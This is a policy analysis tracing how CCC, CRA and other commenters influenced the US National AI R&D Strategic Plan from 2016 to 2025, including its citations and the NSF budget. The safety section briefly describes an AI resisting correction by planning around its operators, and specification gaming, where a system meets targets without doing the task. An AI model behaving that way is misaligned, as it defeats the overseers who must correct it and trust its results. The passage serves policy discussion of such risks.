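| Evaluation | Challenges set by the research community (AI Roadmap) | "benchmarks, testbeds, and community engagement" (2016) | Already there in general terms |
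| Workforce | AI teaching at every level (AI Roadmap) | "AI Instructional Material at All Levels" (2023) | New as a heading, but widely requested |
| Computing infrastructure | Shared computing for academic researchers (AI Roadmap, 2021 response) | "Advanced Computing and Hardware Resources" (2023) | New as a heading, but widely requested |

CCC's strongest claim to have influenced the plans is on reasoning. In 2018 it argued that machine learning was only part of an intelligent system. The drafters included a box in the 2019 plan that asked for research on building learned models into larger reasoning systems, and cited one of CCC's AI Roadmap workshops. They also listed commonsense reasoning, knowledge representation and planning among the subjects that needed work "beyond ML" (machine learning). But others had asked for similar things. AAAI wanted systems with common knowledge about the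 world, and Indiana University wanted integrated systems and more study of how to structure them.

The wording on trustworthy AI barely changed. The 2016 phrase in the table comes from the description of Strategy 4 that Wright and colleagues reproduced. The drafters added "safe" in 2019 and reordered the words in 2023. They reported in 2019 that commenters wanted "greater attention to making AI trustworthy", but that was a common request, and the four societies' letter had addressed it only in terms of reliability.

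The plan's coverage of computing infrastructure changed more. In 2016 the strategy on shared resources had headings for datasets, testing and open-source software, but not for computing power. The 2023 plan added one based on the work of the NAIRR Task Force, the federal group that designed the shared research resource. CCC had asked for shared computing, but in 2018 AAAI also asked for shared infrastructure, and Amazon Web Services asked for "AI-first infrastructure".

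The national research centers proposed in the AI Roadmap closely resemble the National AI Research Institutes, which the 2023 drafters wanted agencies to keep supporting. NSF announced the first institutes in August 2020, a year after the final roadmap. NSF had also supported the roadmap and helped coordinate it, so the idea could have passed from the roadmap to NSF, or from NSF to the roadmap, without a formal comment.

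### Two examples: long-term research and partnerships

Long-term research has been Strategy 1 since 2016. The 2016 plan quoted a 2012 National Research Council report on "the long, unpredictable incubation period" between early research and commercial use. It gave the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples, tracing the foundations of both to the 1960s. The 2012 report contains a version of the "Tire Tracks" chart that CRA used in March 2025, so CRA was offering the government evidence that federal officials had been using for nine years.

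In 2018, CCC and the four societies pressed for fundamental research, which was already a priority in the plan. That priority doesn't seem to have been at much risk, since according to the National Science and Technology Council, nobody who commented that year asked to remove any of the seven strategies. In 2023 the drafters renamed Strategy 1 to cover "fundamental and responsible AI research". CCC had used the word "fundamental" often in its 2018 comments, but the drafters had already used it in 2016.

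Several of CRA's 2025 requests were already in the 2023 edition of the plan, which has passages on "precompetitive" research, NAIRR and "resource-aware" algorithms that use less energy. CRA had more reason to defend these passages in 2025 because officials had announced that they would rewrite the plan. If the passage on energy survives, it will be slightly better evidence of CRA's influence than the other passages would be, since officials did not mention energy among their own examples.

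The strategy on public-private partnerships first appeared in 2019. The National Science and Technology Council said it was added because many commenters had asked the government to work more closely with companies, which were spending heavily on AI and adopting it fast. Microsoft wanted more research partnerships, Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted the government to help bridge the gap between the public and private sectors, and the defense company Anduril wanted incentives for firms to join public programs. CCC's summary of its response includes no such request, so the strategy is weak evidence that CCC influenced the plan, although universities could benefit from it.

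The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked in 2018 for an eighth strategy on legal and regulatory barriers to AI. The drafters did add an eighth strategy, but on partnerships, and said they had deliberately left policy and regulation out of the plan.

### The Commission's analysis of the 2018 responses

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created to advise on AI and national security, analyzed the 2018 comments. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020) concluded that the 2019 update had largely kept the 2016 plan and added the strategy on partnerships. The document became public through a freedom of information request by EPIC, a privacy group.

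The analysis lists nine prominent themes. Public-private collaboration comes first, followed by biased data and better datasets. Others include faster use of AI, the workforce, ethics, and obstacles created by government. Long-term basic research, CCC's main request, is not among the nine, although several respondents asked for it.

NITRD lists 46 responses, and NSCAI has notes on 42 of them. The notes leave out CCC's response, the joint letter that CRA signed, one of IBM's two responses, and a submission from an individual, Michael DeKort. Whoever compiled the notes may have merged the joint letter with AAAI's own response and treated IBM's two as one, but that wouldn't explain why CCC's and DeKort's are missing.

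Because of the omission, someone who relied on these notes would not have learned what CCC wanted. This does not show that the plan's drafters ignored CCC. The notes come from a different body and refer to the 2019 plan as already published. NITRD had received and posted CCC's response, and the drafters cited other CCC work. Complete notes would not necessarily have put basic research on the list, because the existing notes record a request from the National Center for Atmospheric Research for more long-term AI research, and the subject was still left off.

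### Where the plans cite CCC and CRA

The first two strategies of the 2019 plan cite CCC's work six times. The entire 2023 plan, which has 137 endnotes, cites CCC's work twice and CRA's once.

| Plan | Work cited | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI Roadmap web page | General-purpose AI needs sustained research (one of four sources) |
| 2019 | Roadmap workshop on learning and robotics | Learned models should form part of larger reasoning systems |
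| 2019 | AI for Social Good workshop report | "Broad consensus" on funding data quality, software, hardware and security |
| 2019 | Draft AI Roadmap | Background to a workshop on interaction between people and AI |
| 2019 | Roadmap workshop on meaningful interaction | Growing interest in human-AI collaboration |
| 2019 | CCC's Human Technology Frontier task force | Interest in technology that improves human performance |
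| 2023 | AI Roadmap web page | Research on stores of specialized knowledge in standard formats |
| 2023 | CCC's Assured Autonomy workshop report | Testing how people and AI work together, including in virtual environments |
| 2023 | CRA's *Generation CS* enrollment report | Universities are struggling to keep up with student demand |

These citations vary a good deal in value. The three on human-AI collaboration mostly record that CCC had been active in the area. The claim of "broad consensus" rests on CCC's workshop report and an OpenAI blog post, which is weak support. OSTP had also co-hosted that workshop, so the government was partly citing its own event. The citation on reasoning is the most substantial because it supports a specific research priority.

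None of the nine references is to a formal response. When the 2019 plan came out, Wright told CCC's readers that public comments had informed it. Wright linked to CCC's response but did not identify anything in the plan that came from that response.

The drafters sometimes took material directly from responses. AAAI (2018) wrote that the problem of understanding intelligence would not be solved without "significant investments in shared resources and infrastructure". The 2019 plan uses the same seven words, with a footnote to AAAI's response. AAAI also wrote that universities were struggling with the "explosive growth" in students taking AI. The 2023 plan has a very similar sentence that probably came from AAAI, but the drafters cited CRA's *Generation CS* (2017) as the source, a report on enrollment in computer science as a whole.

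The 2023 plan reflects the comments of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, even more closely. CSET's *RFI Response* (2022) argued that common measures such as accuracy "do not provide end-to-end contextual information" about an AI system. For a system that helps to maintain equipment, it said, repair speed and equipment availability matter more than how often the system predicts the right repair. The argument and the example reappear in the plan almost word for word, without a citation. So does CSET's advice to describe the conditions in which a system works badly, so that users can avoid them.

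This is a well-supported example of something "new and specific." It also shows that the citations are an incomplete record, since drafters could use a response without naming it. Comparing CCC's 2022 response with the 2023 plan could reveal similar borrowing, but what CCC asked for that year is not established.

The drafters did not adopt all of CSET's proposals. CSET suggested a ninth strategy on making federal AI research more transparent, including a public database of grants, but the drafters made international collaboration the ninth strategy.

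### How much weight each gave to safety

Other commenters asked for safety research more directly than CRA and CCC did. According to NSCAI's summary, the first of three requests in OpenAI's 2018 response was to prioritize investment in AI safety research. AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", which would learn from how other engineers prevent accidents. It suggested that AI could monitor other systems and shut them down when they behaved dangerously. It also asked officials to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them.

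AAAI was less worried about machines far more capable than people. It said most AI researchers were skeptical of "superintelligent AI", and that false fears should not hold back research. It also thought that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. This is doubtful for a system that can plan around its operators' attempts to stop it, since an ordinary malfunctioning machine does not resist correction.

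In 2022 CSET went further, asking that researchers make progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) before attempting any project with a realistic chance of producing human-like AI. It also cited an estimate that less than 1% of AI research was about security.

The National Science and Technology Council said over 60 people and organizations responded in 2022, and that most of them discussed either ethics or safety and security. The 2023 plan includes a short paragraph on long-term risks. In it, the drafters said more research was needed on "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence and on specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the intended task.

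The drafters did not adopt CSET's condition. Strategy 1 still includes work "moving toward the vision of general-purpose AI", without requiring progress on alignment first. But they dropped the 2016 passage on fostering "human-like AI" and rewrote the discussion of general-purpose systems around large language models and similar technology, as CSET had suggested.

CRA and CCC put less emphasis on safety. The 2018 letter mentioned reliability but not safety, and in March 2025 CRA listed safety among the things that make a system trustworthy. The AI Roadmap came closer to AAAI's position by calling for systems that recognize their own limits. Yolanda Gil co-led the roadmap and submitted AAAI's response, so the overlap is unsurprising. The 2023 plan also includes a problem that CCC had raised in 2018, that parts of a system can each work well and still fail in combination. The drafters called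 testing such systems "one of the most pressing challenges", but cited a federal workshop on AI and cybersecurity as their source. Nothing in CRA's or CCC's known comments on the plan accounts for the paragraph on existential risk.

### The rewritten plan and the money

The rewritten plan had probably not appeared by August 2026. In March, NITRD still described it as a plan that "will map out" three to five years of federal research, and the Wilson Center's August review of the AI Action Plan did not mention it.

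The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest thing to a response to CRA's requests from that spring. In it, the White House backed research on the theory of AI and on new ways to build it, and proposed a program led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to make AI systems easier to understand and control. It also supported a permanent footing for NAIRR, places to test AI in realistic settings, and retraining for workers. All of these resemble CRA recommendations, but the White House received more than 10,000 responses, so they count as "new but widely requested" at best. On energy, the White House focused on increasing the power supply, while CRA had asked for AI that needs less electricity.

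The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2026 conflicted with the comments CRA and CCC made in May 2025, which defended every science. The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by about 57%, from roughly $9.06 billion in 2025 to $3.9 billion. It planned to keep NSF's research on AI and quantum computing at about the same level and cut most other research.

Congress rejected most of the cut. The spending law that the President signed in January 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. Congress does not set one total for AI research across the government, so there is no enacted AI figure to compare with the request. Agencies report their AI spending in an annual supplement to the President's budget. CRA had lobbied against the cuts, as had universities and scientific societies across the country, and Congress does not need a strategic plan to set NSF's budget.
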